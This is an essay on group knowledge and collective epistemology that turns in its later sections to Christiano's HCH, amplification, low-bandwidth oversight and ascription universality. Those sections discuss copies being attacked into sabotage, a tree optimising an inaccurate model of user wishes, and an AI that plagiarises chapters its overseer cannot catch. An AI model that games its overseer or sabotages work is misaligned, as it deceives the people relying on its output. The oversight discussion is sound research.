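Defenders of group knowledge would do better with an example in which a group clearly acts on something that none of its members knows. Lackey discusses one, which she adapted from the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen and which Hiller and Randall quote in full. The 47 members of the UN Population Commission work independently to collect data for a report called *Charting the Progress of Populations*, and each enters the data into a computer, which processes it all. One of the results is that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising. Nobody on the commission, or anywhere else, is aware of this. The computer automatically sends the result to the *New York Times*, which reports that, according to the commission, the birth rate is rising. The commission seems to have told the newspaper something it knew.

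Lackey doubts that the commission has done anything. Lift doors also open automatically, and nobody thinks that is an action. Anyone who counts the computer's message as an action has to explain the difference. Hiller and Randall suggest that the commission is an agent and a lift is not, but they admit that this is not enough, since a sleeping man is also an agent and his snoring is not an action.

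Lackey's own account of group assertion suggests a better answer. As Ball explains, she holds that a group can assert something through a spokesperson its members appoint, such as a lawyer, even when the spokesperson is not a member and no member asserts it. The commission's members similarly arranged for a computer to report their results, so its message is plausibly the commission's assertion, just as an automatic bank statement is the bank's. Lackey could object that a lawyer understands what he is asserting and a computer does not. In any case, a bank is responsible for its statements even when they are wrong, so a group's true assertion is weak evidence that the group knew what it asserted.

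Lackey's deeper point is that if the commission believed the birth rate was rising, its belief would have no connection with how it would vote. Suppose that it had to vote on whether to increase funding for programmes for Latinos. The members would vote against the increase because they would have no evidence that the rate was rising.

Hiller and Randall reply that the knowledge-action principle needs an unstated condition, that the circumstances are suitable for using the knowledge. Someone caught off guard by a question may give the wrong answer even though she knows the right one, and a ballot of the members is likewise the wrong way to use what the commission knows. But a person caught off guard will usually remember the answer if she has a few minutes to think, whereas the commission's members could think for a year without working out the birth rate unless one of them looked at the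 output.

Hiller and Randall's stronger reply changes the story. Before the results are in, the commission decides that its vote will automatically go in favour of more funding if the birth rate is rising and against it if the rate is falling. An intern who has not seen the figures then presses a button. The computer's result now explains how the commission votes, although nobody is aware of it. Hiller and Randall think that groups typically work like this. A person has to cope with all sorts of situations, but people set up groups for limited purposes and give them devices to match, so a group can use what it knows only in the ways its members have arranged.

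This answers Lackey's complaint that the result has no connection with what the commission does, but it does not establish that the commission knows the result. A family that sets its heating to come on whenever the kitchen falls below 16 degrees has made the same sort of arrangement, and it would be odd to say that the family knows the kitchen is cold while they are all asleep. The members of the commission all know what they decided to do in each case, and the computer determines which case applies. Hiller and Randall say they are only defending their view against Lackey, not arguing for it from scratch, and as a defence the reply succeeds.

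### When most scientists believe the opposite

Lackey's other objection concerns defeaters. She distinguishes psychological defeaters, which are doubts or contrary beliefs a person has, from normative defeaters, which are those the person ought to have, given the evidence available to them.

In the example, which Carter quotes, Lackey extends Bird's story. Many scientists who have never come across Dr N.'s paper come to believe that d is false. They agree on this at conferences, assert it in lectures, apply for grants that assume it, and approve cancer drugs that depend on it. Believing that d is false would normally stop an individual from knowing d. Lackey asks whether the scientists' belief also stops the community from knowing d.

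If members' disbelief in d removes the community's knowledge of d, Bird faces two difficulties. Scientists disagree a great deal, so there may be much less social knowledge than he supposes. It also seems arbitrary that members' beliefs could remove the community's knowledge when they are not needed to produce it. If members' disbelief does not remove that knowledge, the community knows d while believing that d is false, which no rational person could do. Bird could avoid this by saying that knowledge does not require belief, but Lackey thinks he would then be unable to distinguish what a group knows from what it could find out.

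Lackey's charge of arbitrariness is the weakest part of her argument. Hiller and Randall point out that if the paper had appeared in the library without anyone having written it or justified its contents, the community would not know the result. So minds did contribute to the knowledge, though they were the minds of people in the past. Simion observes that Bird allows present members' beliefs to support a group's knowledge, and denies only that they always have to.

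The worry that too little social knowledge would be left can also be answered. As Simion says, contrary opinion may weaken the case for a claim and still leave it strong enough for knowledge. For example, a few dissenters do not overturn a result that a hundred laboratories have repeated. Hiller and Randall welcome the conclusion that science contains less knowledge than people think. Povich suspects that any plausible account will have this consequence, and he doubts that scientists would have more knowledge on Lackey's own account.

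Povich also offers a bolder reply, that the community's knowledge of d defeats its belief that d is false, not the other way round. He draws on Alvin Goldman's 1979 account, on which a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable method available that would have led her to a different belief had she also used it. Searching the published literature is such a method. For individual scientists it would mean gathering new evidence, which Goldman excludes, but Povich thinks that for the community it is more like a person searching her memory. The scientists could have searched but did not, so on this argument their shared belief that d is false is unjustified.

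He is probably right that the belief is unjustified, but it doesn't follow that the community still knows d. Suppose a woman learned years ago that the chemist closes at five, but has since come to believe, for no good reason, that it closes at six. She may still have the old memory somewhere, but we would not say she knows that the chemist closes at five. Povich considers a version in which the scientists have misleading evidence against d, and allows that the two sides might then cancel out: the papers that wrongly suggest d is false would undermine the community's knowledge of d, while Dr N.'s paper would undermine its belief that d is false. That is reasonable, and it means the community no longer knows d.

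Povich's last suggestion is to do without defeaters. Some philosophers hold that we must not believe what we do not know. The community breaks this rule when it believes that d is false, which would explain why it seems irrational even if it still knows d. Povich adds that scientists seem to follow such a rule, since they retract results that come into dispute. But the woman who is wrong about the chemist also breaks this rule, and that gives us no reason to say that she still knows when the chemist closes.

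Bird's best course is therefore to accept that the community stops knowing d once its members reject it, and he gives up little by doing so. Carter mentions another problem with the example. If scientists cared enough about d to hold conferences on it, and Dr N.'s paper was available through the normal channels, somebody would have found it. If nobody did, perhaps the paper was not as accessible as Bird's account requires, and the community had already lost the knowledge.

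Carter also argues that defeaters are as much of a problem for joint acceptance accounts of group belief, although Lackey did not aim this objection at them. If a group believes only what its members jointly accept, contrary evidence that every member privately believes will not count against the group's view until they jointly accept it. Lackey's example of the tobacco company that ignores the research on cancer relies on the same weakness.

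### Knowing and being in a position to know

Lackey thinks that, even if Bird can answer both objections, the community is better described as being in a position to know what Dr N.'s paper reports than as knowing it. She compares the paper to a letter, lying unopened on your desk, in which a friend confesses to a crime. You could learn of the crime by opening the envelope, but you do not yet know about it. She adds that someone who has good reason to open an envelope and does not can be to blame for her ignorance. If access to information were enough for knowing it, that person would not be ignorant.

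Povich replies that the comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. The reader of the letter has never known what it contains, whereas the question is whether the community already knows what is in the paper. He thinks the right comparison is with a memory that a person is not currently thinking about. His reply is fair, but it gives no way to choose between the two comparisons.

Kallestrup offers a way to choose by distinguishing a belief that a person has without thinking about it from a mere tendency to form one. If a car drives past while you are deep in conversation, you may believe that it went by even though you never consciously considered it, and you could report it straight away if asked. A person who merely has a tendency to believe something would come to believe it if she considered the matter, but she would still have to recognise that her evidence supports it. Kallestrup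 holds that knowledge requires actual belief, though not conscious thought. Dr N.'s result is in nobody's memory, so the community has only a tendency to believe it.

Hiller and Randall (2023) reply to Kallestrup in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*. They accept the distinction but think it depends on whether a group is organised to use the information. Scientists routinely consult indexes that may lead them to forgotten articles, so a forgotten result can still be among the community's beliefs. A group with the same archive but no regular practice of searching it would have only a tendency to believe what is there. Hiller and Randall had argued in their earlier article that a clue in a long-buried record is not part of what a police department knows if its officers look in the archive only when they happen to need something.

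They also distinguish beliefs someone has learned and stored from those she has never considered but could easily infer. Stored beliefs can be hard to retrieve. A group whose computer network is down still knows what is in its files, just as a person may need time to recall something she knows. But a belief that has not been stored counts as knowledge only if it is easy to infer. Mathematicians who will take three years to prove a theorem do not know the proof in the first week, even though they have everything they need to find it.

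Their appeal to regular practice is more plausible than an appeal to mere accessibility, but it does not fit what we say about individuals. A careful doctor may look up every dose in a reliable handbook before she writes a prescription, but she does not know the dose of a drug she has never looked up, only where to find it. If her habit does not give her knowledge of a page she has never read, a defender of Bird has to explain why a similar habit gives a community knowledge of a paper that none of its living members has read.

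Hiller and Randall answer that groups can hold information in ways that people do not. They call themselves pluralists about group knowledge. One group may know something because its directors do, another because its members have committed themselves to it, and another because of its instruments or archives. In their version of the Chicago case, the police computer prints out Jimmy's whereabouts and nobody looks at the page. They say that the printout itself is the department's knowledge. They doubt that groups have minds and are not sure whether to say that groups have beliefs. One option they defend is that a group can have knowledge without belief if it has something else that serves the same function. They compare belief to the spring in a mousetrap. The usual kind must have a spring, but something without one can still be a mousetrap if it catches mice in another way.

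This position is consistent, and Lackey has not refuted it, but it makes the disagreement partly about words. Lackey can agree with Hiller and Randall about what the printout contains, how reliable it is, what it causes and who has read it. They disagree about whether this is similar enough to a person's knowledge to be called knowledge.

### Lackey's own account

Lackey rejects both joint acceptance accounts and the simple summative view. In her article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes groups as agents in their own right whose justified beliefs are nevertheless constrained by those of their members. Simion quotes the full account from the book, on which a group justifiedly believes something if and only if two conditions hold:

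- **Members' beliefs.** A significant percentage of the operative members justifiedly believe it, and the grounds for their beliefs are coherent when one adds them together.
- **Full disclosure.** If the members disclosed all the relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their own and the group's standards of evidence require, the result would still make the claim sufficiently probable.

The condition on members' beliefs, which resembles Lackey's account of group belief, excludes the cases of Dr N.'s forgotten paper and the UN commission. The condition on disclosure prevents a group from being justified merely because its members have not shared their evidence. It would apply to the foreperson and the detective, who each know that Daisy's husband is guilty but whose combined evidence would point to his innocence.

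Lackey calls her view neither summative nor non-summative, and Ball finds it hard to classify. It goes beyond the summative view, as in the case of the prison guards, because it requires the members' grounds to fit together. But she agrees with the summative view that a group knows something only if some of its operative members believe it. As Ball notes, her rejection of Bird's view follows from her account of group belief and the assumption that knowledge requires belief. The account is therefore not an independent argument against Bird.

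Simion objects that Lackey's account gives too much weight to those in charge. In Simion's example, almost everyone in the country of Darmania believes in witches without any evidence, and only the king and his three ministers know that there are none. Simion says Lackey's account implies that the Darmanians justifiedly believe that witches do not exist, which is plainly wrong. If instead only the king and his ministers believe in witches, it seems right to say that Darmanians know there are none. Lackey could reply that "Darmanians" refers to the people, whereas the operative members decide what the Darmanian state believes. Simion thinks that similar cases are possible for organised groups such as a philosophy department. But in both versions of the Darmania example, some members hold the view attributed to the group, so neither supports the claim that a group can know something no member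 knows.

Nagel (2023) raises a more serious problem in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*. Lackey ties a group's belief to its members' beliefs partly so that a company cannot choose its evidence to suit its interests. Nagel points out that a company could choose its members instead. Philip Morris could enlarge its board until those who know that smoking is dangerous were a small minority. The new members could be people who have never heard of the danger, or people to whom the company has given carefully selected studies that found no harm. On Lackey's account of belief, the company would then sincerely believe that smoking is harmless, and its belief might count as justified, depending on how one understands evidence and full disclosure. Yet the company would be no less responsible for the harm. Nagel concludes that responsibility, which Lackey relies on throughout her book, may be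 a poor guide to what a group believes.

### Kallestrup's middle position

Kallestrup agrees with Lackey about Dr N. but not about groups in general. He rejects the summative view but holds that everything a group knows depends on its members, so notebooks, libraries and computers do not independently affect what the group knows.

Besides the jury that has to ignore a false rumour, Kallestrup's main example is Bird's version of the story about the physicist, the mathematician and their assistant. Dr X shows that p, Dr Y proves that if p is true, so is q, and the assistant publishes q before X or Y knows that it has been proved. Kallestrup thinks that the team knows q and would still know it if the library that held the paper burned down, because X and Y would remember their parts. But if the journal burned, the scientific community would lose its supposed knowledge of d, though no scientist's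 mind had changed. Kallestrup takes this as a sign that it was never knowledge.

The example also lets him answer Lackey's argument about action. X and Y each act on what they know by sending their work to the assistant. They planned how the parts would fit together, so it is no accident that the team submits a paper with a true and well-supported conclusion. This shows how a group can act rationally on a conclusion that none of its members know. The answer does not extend to the Dr N case, where no scientist has knowledge that connects with d as X's and Y's knowledge connects with the paper's conclusion.

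It is less clear that the team knows q. Kallestrup says that the team believes q in the way you believe a car went by, because X and Y could easily retrieve it from memory if they talked. But each remembers only one premise, so they would have to infer q rather than recall it. The inference is very easy, but so was the one the three Chicago police officers could have drawn about Jimmy if they had met.

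Kallestrup relies partly on the assistant, who deliberately draws the conclusion q from the two results. If the assistant understands what he is doing, q is a trusted conclusion, and he may well know it. In that case, if he belongs to the team, the team knows something that one of its members knows. If he does not, an outsider has done the work that was supposed to make q the team's knowledge. If he only slots two documents into a prepared draft, no one has drawn the conclusion, and the UN commission's computer could do everything he does. It is not clear in any of these versions that the team knows something no member knows, and knows it for reasons that depend only on its members.

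In his 2025 article, Kallestrup defends the summative view against the charge that it credits groups with too much knowledge, but he writes that many of the examples of groups knowing more than their members seem compelling.

Nagel presents a harder case for both Lackey and Kallestrup. She thinks that Google knows where she had dinner on the first night of a conference. She had searched for a restaurant in Google's browser, found her way there with Google Maps, stayed for about 90 minutes and used the map again to get back to her hotel. She is sure that nobody at Google looked at these data, and she believes that doing so would have broken the company's privacy rules. But the data changed how Google dealt with her. Starbucks, by contrast, does not know that she bought a coffee with cash that morning. Her barista has probably forgotten her, and nothing at the company will change because of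 the purchase.

Lackey's objection about action has little force here, because Google's systems constantly use such information for the purposes for which the company built them. The system is also quite unlike a thermostat, because it draws conclusions from many sources, predicts what people will do and adjusts to how they respond. Since no employee is aware of the conclusion, Google's knowledge, if it is knowledge, also does not supervene on its members' minds.

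Nagel suggests that programs such as Google Maps might count among the company's operative members. Hiller and Randall consider a similar proposal about the police computer and reply that a printout is hardly an agent, though they admit that the line is not easy to draw. If the program is a member and knows where Nagel ate, then Google knows only what one of its members knows, and the summative view still holds with a wider idea of membership. If the program is only a tool, then Google is the best example so far of a group that knows something none of its members knows. Anyone who still denies this has to hold that nothing counts as knowledge until somebody believes it.

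## HCH in 2016 and who knows the answer of a tree of copies

It is hard to say whether Google knows where Nagel ate, partly because it is unclear whether its programs know anything. That difficulty goes away if every working part of the group is a person. Paul Christiano (2018) imagined such a group in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. So when Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called the process HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

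Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. If such a system is to follow a person's judgment on questions too hard for the person to judge unaided, someone has to define that judgment. Christiano proposed defining it as whatever the person would say with the help of HCH, which he thought was the best way so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Nobody can run an endless tree of people, so he also defined versions that someone might build. In one, a program predicts what a person would say after consulting the program itself. He hoped that such a system could be as capable as the program inside it and still reflect the person's judgment, but he was not sure of either.

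HCH has two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think, as Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the article. Hugh with an hour per copy gives a different tree from Hugh with a day per copy, or from his sister with an hour. Time spent waiting for an answer does not count. The copy who gives the final answer is the root of the tree, and a copy who answers without consulting anyone is a leaf.

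Another reader asked how the consulting ever ends. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. A reader called Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split up the rest. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture with three lemmas, and ask a copy to prove each one. Those copies can split their lemmas further or report that they got stuck. Copies in different branches do not hear from one another, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

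Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if questions can be passed on forever. If Hugh always passes the question on, any answer fits the definition, because the machine outputs Hugh's answer and Hugh repeats the machine's output. Hardwig had argued that a chain of people trusting one another must end with someone who has the evidence, but this chain never ends. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied such schemes, avoids the problem by allowing only a fixed number of calls to copies. HCH is the limiting case, with no bound on the number of calls.

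### Is 2,027 prime?

In a small example, someone asks Hugh whether 2,027 is prime, and each copy has two minutes, enough for one careful long division or for reading a few short answers. Hugh remembers that a number that is not prime has a prime divisor no larger than its square root. Since 45 × 45 is 2,025 and 46 × 46 is 2,116, he has to test only the fourteen primes from 2 to 43. The root asks one copy about the first seven and another about the other seven. Each of these two asks seven leaves to test one prime each, which makes sixteen calls in all.

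| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 37 | 41 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 26 | 12 | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Every division leaves a remainder, so the two copies in the middle each report that none of their primes divides 2,027, and the root answers "prime". None of the seventeen copies did more than one division, and the root did none.

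The leaf who divided by 19 knows that the remainder is 13. Being Hugh, he may guess why he was asked, but he does not know how the other divisions came out, so he does not know that 2,027 is prime. The root does seem to know it. He believes it, it is true, and he has a sound argument that rests on two reports from people he has every reason to trust. He is better placed than Hardwig's layman, who cannot judge a cancer researcher's competence, because his informants are copies of him and he knows how good he is at long division.

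His position is close to that of a man who does one division a day for two weeks, writes down each result, and reads his notes on the fifteenth day. That man clearly knows 2,027 is prime, though he may not remember doing any of the divisions. Ought treats notes left by one copy for the next as an alternative to calling several copies.

The root's trust is reasonable even if Hugh is a little careless. Suppose he gets one long division in a hundred wrong. If a number is not prime, the tree will call it prime only if the leaf given its divisor makes a mistake, which happens at most about once in a hundred tries. A mistake that Hugh always makes is more serious. If he wrongly remembers that testing the primes below 40 is enough, the tree will call 1,763 prime, although it is 41 × 43, and no copy will object because they all remember the same wrong rule.

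Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* makes the same distinction about honesty. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn". A large enough group of his copies could overrule the rare copy who had such a day. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

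### Whether the tree knows it

If the root is the tree's only operative member, because only he answers on its behalf, then the operative-member version of the summative view implies that the tree knows 2,027 is prime. The majority version implies that it doesn't, since sixteen of the seventeen copies don't know this. Lackey's account gives the same result as the operative-member version, because the root justifiedly believes the answer, and the evidence would support it if all seventeen copies disclosed what they had found.

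Hardwig's two options also apply to the tree. If people can know things vicariously, the root knows the answer and we don't need to treat the tree as a knower. If they cannot, the root can say only "we know", and the knower is the seventeen copies together. Hardwig suggested that the philosopher Charles Peirce may have meant something like this when he called the community of inquirers the primary knower. The communal answer suits the tree better than it suited the physicists, since every copy understands long division and the rule about square roots. But the tree also has less need of a communal answer, because the root could work out the result alone with enough time. Faulkner would allow a third description, on which the result is collective knowledge but the tree is not a knower.

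On Gilbert's account, it is harder to attribute knowledge to the tree. A leaf deals only with the copy who asked him and may not know how many others there are, so the copies have not openly committed themselves to anything. Hugh could resolve before the copying that all his copies will stand by whatever the root says. Each copy would then remember the resolution, know that the others remember it, and so on, which would give them common knowledge of it without any messages. But it would still be a personal decision, which each copy could drop by changing his mind, as Hugh could have, whereas no one can withdraw from a joint commitment on his own. To believe something as a body, the copies would have to commit themselves to one another after the copying.

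The logic of distributed knowledge cannot describe what the tree achieved, because identical copies together have no more distributed knowledge than one copy. The algorithmic version describes it better, because a single copy given two minutes has to return "?", while the tree returns "Yes".

The tree does fairly well on Bird's conditions. It produces a statement, its fourteen divisions rule out false ones, and the person who asked can use the answer. But Bird also requires a group whose members depend on one another's work. In the tree, copies depend only on those below them, so a leaf could do his division even if the rest of the tree did not exist.

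So most of the accounts that credit the tree with knowledge do so because the root has that knowledge. The example gives no reason to think that a group can know something none of its members knows.

### An answer the root has not read

The verdicts change if the root passes on something he has not looked at. Christiano discussed a stronger form of HCH in which copies can use pointers. A pointer is like a link to a document, and a copy can send it on without opening it.

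Suppose someone asks which of 500 pesticides harm bees, and the root puts together a forty-page report from parts that other copies have sent him as links, which he has no time to open. Page 31 correctly says that a certain spray kills bees. The root has good reason to believe that whatever the report says is right, but he has never heard of the spray, so he does not know that it kills bees. The copy who wrote page 31 does know this, from his own reading and what his leaves told him. He does not answer on the tree's behalf, so on Lackey's account and the operative-member version of the summative view, the tree does not know it, even though one of its copies does. A report too long for the root to read does not produce knowledge that no member has, as long as each sentence has an author who understood it.

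A long program is slightly different, because people usually care whether the whole thing works. Each copy may know that his own part does what it should, while nobody has checked that the parts work together. If the root planned how they fit, he may know that the program works without reading any of the code. If nobody planned this, nobody knows that the program works, and it is hard to see how the tree could know it either.

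Links can also produce a sentence that nobody has read in full. Suppose the tree has to find the highest of 1,024 sealed bids, and no copy may open more than two. The copies run a knockout competition. Leaves compare the bids in pairs, and the copies above them pass links to the winners on to the next round without opening them. In the last of the 1,023 comparisons, a leaf opens a bid of £8,410 from a Mrs Patel and one of £8,395 from another bidder, and reports that the first is higher, without knowing that this is the last comparison. The root then sends the questioner the message "The highest bid is this one", with a link that the root has not opened.

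Mrs Patel's bid is the highest, and the tree would have found the highest bid whoever had made it. But no copy knows that hers is the highest. The root is like an awards presenter holding a sealed envelope, who knows that the person named inside has won but not who that person is.

| Account | "2,027 is prime" | "Mrs Patel's bid is the highest" |
|---|---|---|
| Summative view (operative members) | Tree knows, because the root does | Tree does not know |
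| Hardwig, knowing on trust | Root knows | Nobody knows |
| Hardwig, community as knower | Tree knows | Tree knows only if no member need draw the conclusion |
| Joint commitment | Tree has no belief | Tree has no belief |
| Distributed knowledge | No more than one copy has | Tree has it |
| Bird | Tree knows, if it is a group | Tree knows, if it is a group |
| Lackey | Tree knows, because the root does | Tree does not know |

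The verdict on distributed knowledge is different here because the leaves get outside information when they open the bids. After the first 512 comparisons, the copies have seen every bid between them, so they already have distributed knowledge that Mrs Patel's is the highest, nine rounds before the competition ends. Their evidence is also better than the Chicago police's, because the bids settle the question.

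This is a better case for Bird than the police computer's print-out. A sceptic could say that a machine drew the print-out's conclusion and that machines know nothing. In the auction, people who understood what they were doing made every comparison, and Hugh designed the competition knowing that it would work. Povich would presumably compare the unopened bid to a memory that a person is not thinking about, but nobody in the tree has ever thought that Mrs Patel's bid is the highest, so there is nothing to remember. It seems more accurate to say, as Lackey does of Dr N.'s paper, that the tree is in a position to know. The root could learn the answer in a second by opening the link.

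Anyone who credits the tree with this knowledge must also give up the view that a group's knowledge supervenes on its members' minds. If a fault swapped two of the links on their way up, the tree would name the wrong bid, even though no copy's thoughts would have changed. The links serve the same purpose as the list of names that the Pi Society lost in the fire.

### Copies who see only a few words

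Christiano thought that larger trees could do far more than arithmetic. A reader asked him what was the hardest problem a tree could solve with ten levels, if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it could go roughly "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus. Counting the root as the first level, this tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies, who would do about three million years of work between them. (Ought set out to test with real people how well they can split up problems in this way.)

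If Christiano's guess is right, the root could give a correct answer about black holes without being able to follow a textbook on them. Hardwig imagines a similar situation, in which an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials but has no idea what a quark is, and he asks whether he then knows that a quark is a fundamental particle. It would be more natural to say that he knows the sentence is true. The same goes for the root, and possibly for every copy in the tree. The root could understand the answer about 2,027, because he could have done any of the divisions himself.

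Christiano's plan to protect the copies from harmful arguments reduces each copy's share of the work much further. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he calls a series of messages an attack if it causes a copy to stop cooperating honestly. He hopes to break every question into pieces so simple that none could be an attack, which would make the group harder to corrupt than any one copy. This works only if people can check the simple messages. Christiano estimates that someone who wrote a test question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks at least ten times as often as random testing. He feels fairly safe about a copy who can receive 100 million different messages, but unsafe about one who can receive 10³⁰.

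William Saunders calculated in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that those numbers correspond to about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image. He calls this low-bandwidth oversight. With high-bandwidth oversight, a copy has between fifteen minutes and a day and may read as much as he can. A low-bandwidth copy can still pass on material he has not looked at, as the root did with Mrs Patel's bid.

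Saunders concludes from this that a lookup table, used often enough, could do anything the low-bandwidth tree can. If Hugh can receive only a limited number of different messages, someone could write down his reply to each in an enormous table. Replacing every copy of Hugh with the table would not change the answers. Any understanding the copies have while they work therefore makes no difference to the answer, although Hugh's understanding did go into the replies in the table.

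Some abilities disappear when the pieces get this small. Christiano accepts that translation will be worse if no translator may see a whole sentence, and that after enough splitting the tree may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He is more hopeful about pictures. One copy can recognize a cat by its pointed ears, another can say that the left ear has two edges meeting at about 60 degrees, and so on down to single pixels. A reader of Saunders's article replied that this works only when people can explain what they see. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how. In that case, one Hugh who sees the whole photograph knows something that a billion copies, each looking at a few pixels, may never work out.

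### The stadium and the Chinese room

A low-bandwidth tree looks like a crowd of clerks following rules they do not understand. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov described such a crowd in his short story *The Game* (1961). Professor Zarubin persuades 1,400 young mathematicians at a congress to play a game in the Lenin Stadium in Moscow. They sit in blocks on the grass and pass binary numbers to one another according to rules he has read out. The narrator cuts each number he hears to its first four digits and tells the next person the result. He does this about seventy times and finds it dull.

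The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they were doing, and whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does. He then tells them they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The crowd had acted as a Ural computer. The Georgian delegation held Zarubin's program, the Ukrainian delegation the grammar and the Russian delegation the dictionary. The result was "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator blames the student from Saratov for the error.

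Zarubin concludes that machines cannot think, since the players translated the sentence without thinking about it. A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody supposes a single neuron has thoughts, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin asks whether, in that case, the air over the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could conceive. Golovin sits down, though Zarubin has only made the objection sound silly without answering it.

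The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people push under the door. His replies convince them that a Chinese speaker is inside, although he understands no Chinese. He concludes that programming a computer can make it seem to understand a language but cannot make it really understand. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is the same as Golovin's. Its proponents argue that the man does not understand Chinese, but that he is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese.

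Whether a system understands a language is a different question from whether anyone knows the answer it produces. Once Zarubin had decoded the output, he knew what the Portuguese sentence meant, apart from the last word, and so did everyone he told. They did not need to know Portuguese, just as readers of a translated novel do not need to know the original language. Before he decoded it, nobody had read the translation. The objection about understanding adds little to the case against saying that the stadium knew it at that point. Someone who thinks that the UN commission knew about the birth rate before anyone read its computer's report can also say that the stadium knew the translation.

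The tree that tested 2,027 differs from the stadium, even though its messages were short. A leaf who divides 2,027 by 19 knows what he is doing and could explain it, while a delegate who turns six binary digits into four has no idea what they stand for. So the size of a message matters less than whether it means anything to the person who gets it. Under Saunders's limits, a tree could test 2,027 in much the same way. But if the number had a million digits, no copy could read all of it, and each would work on a few digits at a time, rather like the delegates.

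People who understand what they are doing can also notice mistakes. No delegate could have spotted the misprint "ekkedt", because none of them saw the sentence. A copy who may read ten words at once could have seen the whole sentence and sent it back. Saunders's table would do this only if Hugh had already written a suitable reply to that misprint. This is one reason to care whether members understand their parts, even if their understanding doesn't change the answer when everything goes well.

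Christiano also warns that a group can go wrong even if each copy behaves well. One copy might ask "What does the user want?", get back a rough description, and then ask another copy which action would be best according to it. Both questions seem harmless, but together they make the tree search for whatever action scores best on an inaccurate description of the user's wishes. No copy has decided that this is a good idea, and there may be no copy that knows it is happening. Christiano thinks the person being copied would have to understand this danger in advance, since being sensible about each question as it arrives is not enough.

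### One person or many

This argument treats Hugh's copies as a group, though one could object that they are all the same person. They start with the same memories, but they differ as soon as they receive their questions. The leaf who divided by 19 knows that the remainder is 13, and the leaf who divided by 23 does not. A single knower would have to both know this and not know it at the same moment, so for the purpose of deciding who knows what, the copies are seventeen different people.

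Hugh's copies are still a strange group. Bird's scientists depend on one another because they have different skills, whereas the copies all have the same skills and need one another only because each has limited time, so any of them could have taken any place in the tree. They also lack the independence that made the vote of the 199 such good evidence.

We can test how much this matters by having Hugh do all seventeen jobs himself, one after another, forgetting each as soon as he has written down the result. At the end he reads in two notes that none of the primes divides 2,027, and he knows that it is prime. Now suppose he runs the auction the same way. He has written in his last note that the highest bid is in the envelope on the left, but he has forgotten what he saw when he opened it. He does not know that Mrs Patel has won until he looks again. Some philosophers would say that the envelope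 is part of his memory, so he does know, but most people would not. In both cases we reach the same verdict about Hugh alone as about the root. It therefore matters whether anyone has taken in the answer, even if the copies are only Hugh and not a group.

There may also be no copies at all. In the version of HCH that uses prediction, a program first learns to predict what Hugh says unaided. It then learns to predict what he says when he can consult its first version, and so on, with a round of training for each level. After enough rounds, the program might answer "prime" for 2,027 in a single step, without anybody having divided it by anything. The person who asked could rely on the program's track record, but there would be no leaf who knew about 19 and no root who had put the reports together. The question would again be whether a program can know something, as it was with Google. In *Towards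 formalizing universality*, Christiano later set that question aside and asked instead whether such a system is better informed than any simpler computation, a condition he calls ascription universality.

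## Ascription universality in 2019 and comparing beliefs without defining knowledge

Christiano wanted to be able to say that a tree of copies knows at least as much as an AI system it supervises. In January 2020, Rohin Shah explained why this matters in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Suppose an overseer trains an AI to write novels by giving higher scores to better ones, and the AI copies its best chapters from an obscure book. If the overseer cannot search every book, it will score those chapters highly, and the training will reward plagiarism. Arbital's *Informed oversight* warns that overseeing an AI in this way can be difficult even for a smarter overseer, which may still lack a fact that the AI is using.

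In Christiano's solution, as Shah reports it, the overseer scores each possible action by how good it expects the result to be, and the AI chooses the action with the highest score. So whenever the AI chooses one action over another, the overseer believes the chosen one is better. If we trust the overseer's beliefs more than both the AI's and our own, we must believe this too. The argument fails if the AI stops choosing the highest-scoring action, as it might in situations unlike its training. The argument also needs a definition of trusting one set of beliefs more than another, which Christiano proposed in January 2019 in *Towards formalizing universality*.

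Christiano worked with sets of beliefs. He did not use the natural requirement that the overseer know whatever the AI knows, because he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He also could not just compare how much information the two have, because he was interested in the different conclusions that systems can draw from the same data. For example, one copy of a system and a thousand copies can reach different conclusions when they test whether a number is prime.

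### How the definition works

Christiano starts by ascribing beliefs to the overseer based on its answers to questions. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and it answers "probably", then we say it believes there probably are. This method would not work for someone who speaks only Spanish or who lies, but Christiano needs it only for a system that people have set up to answer their questions.

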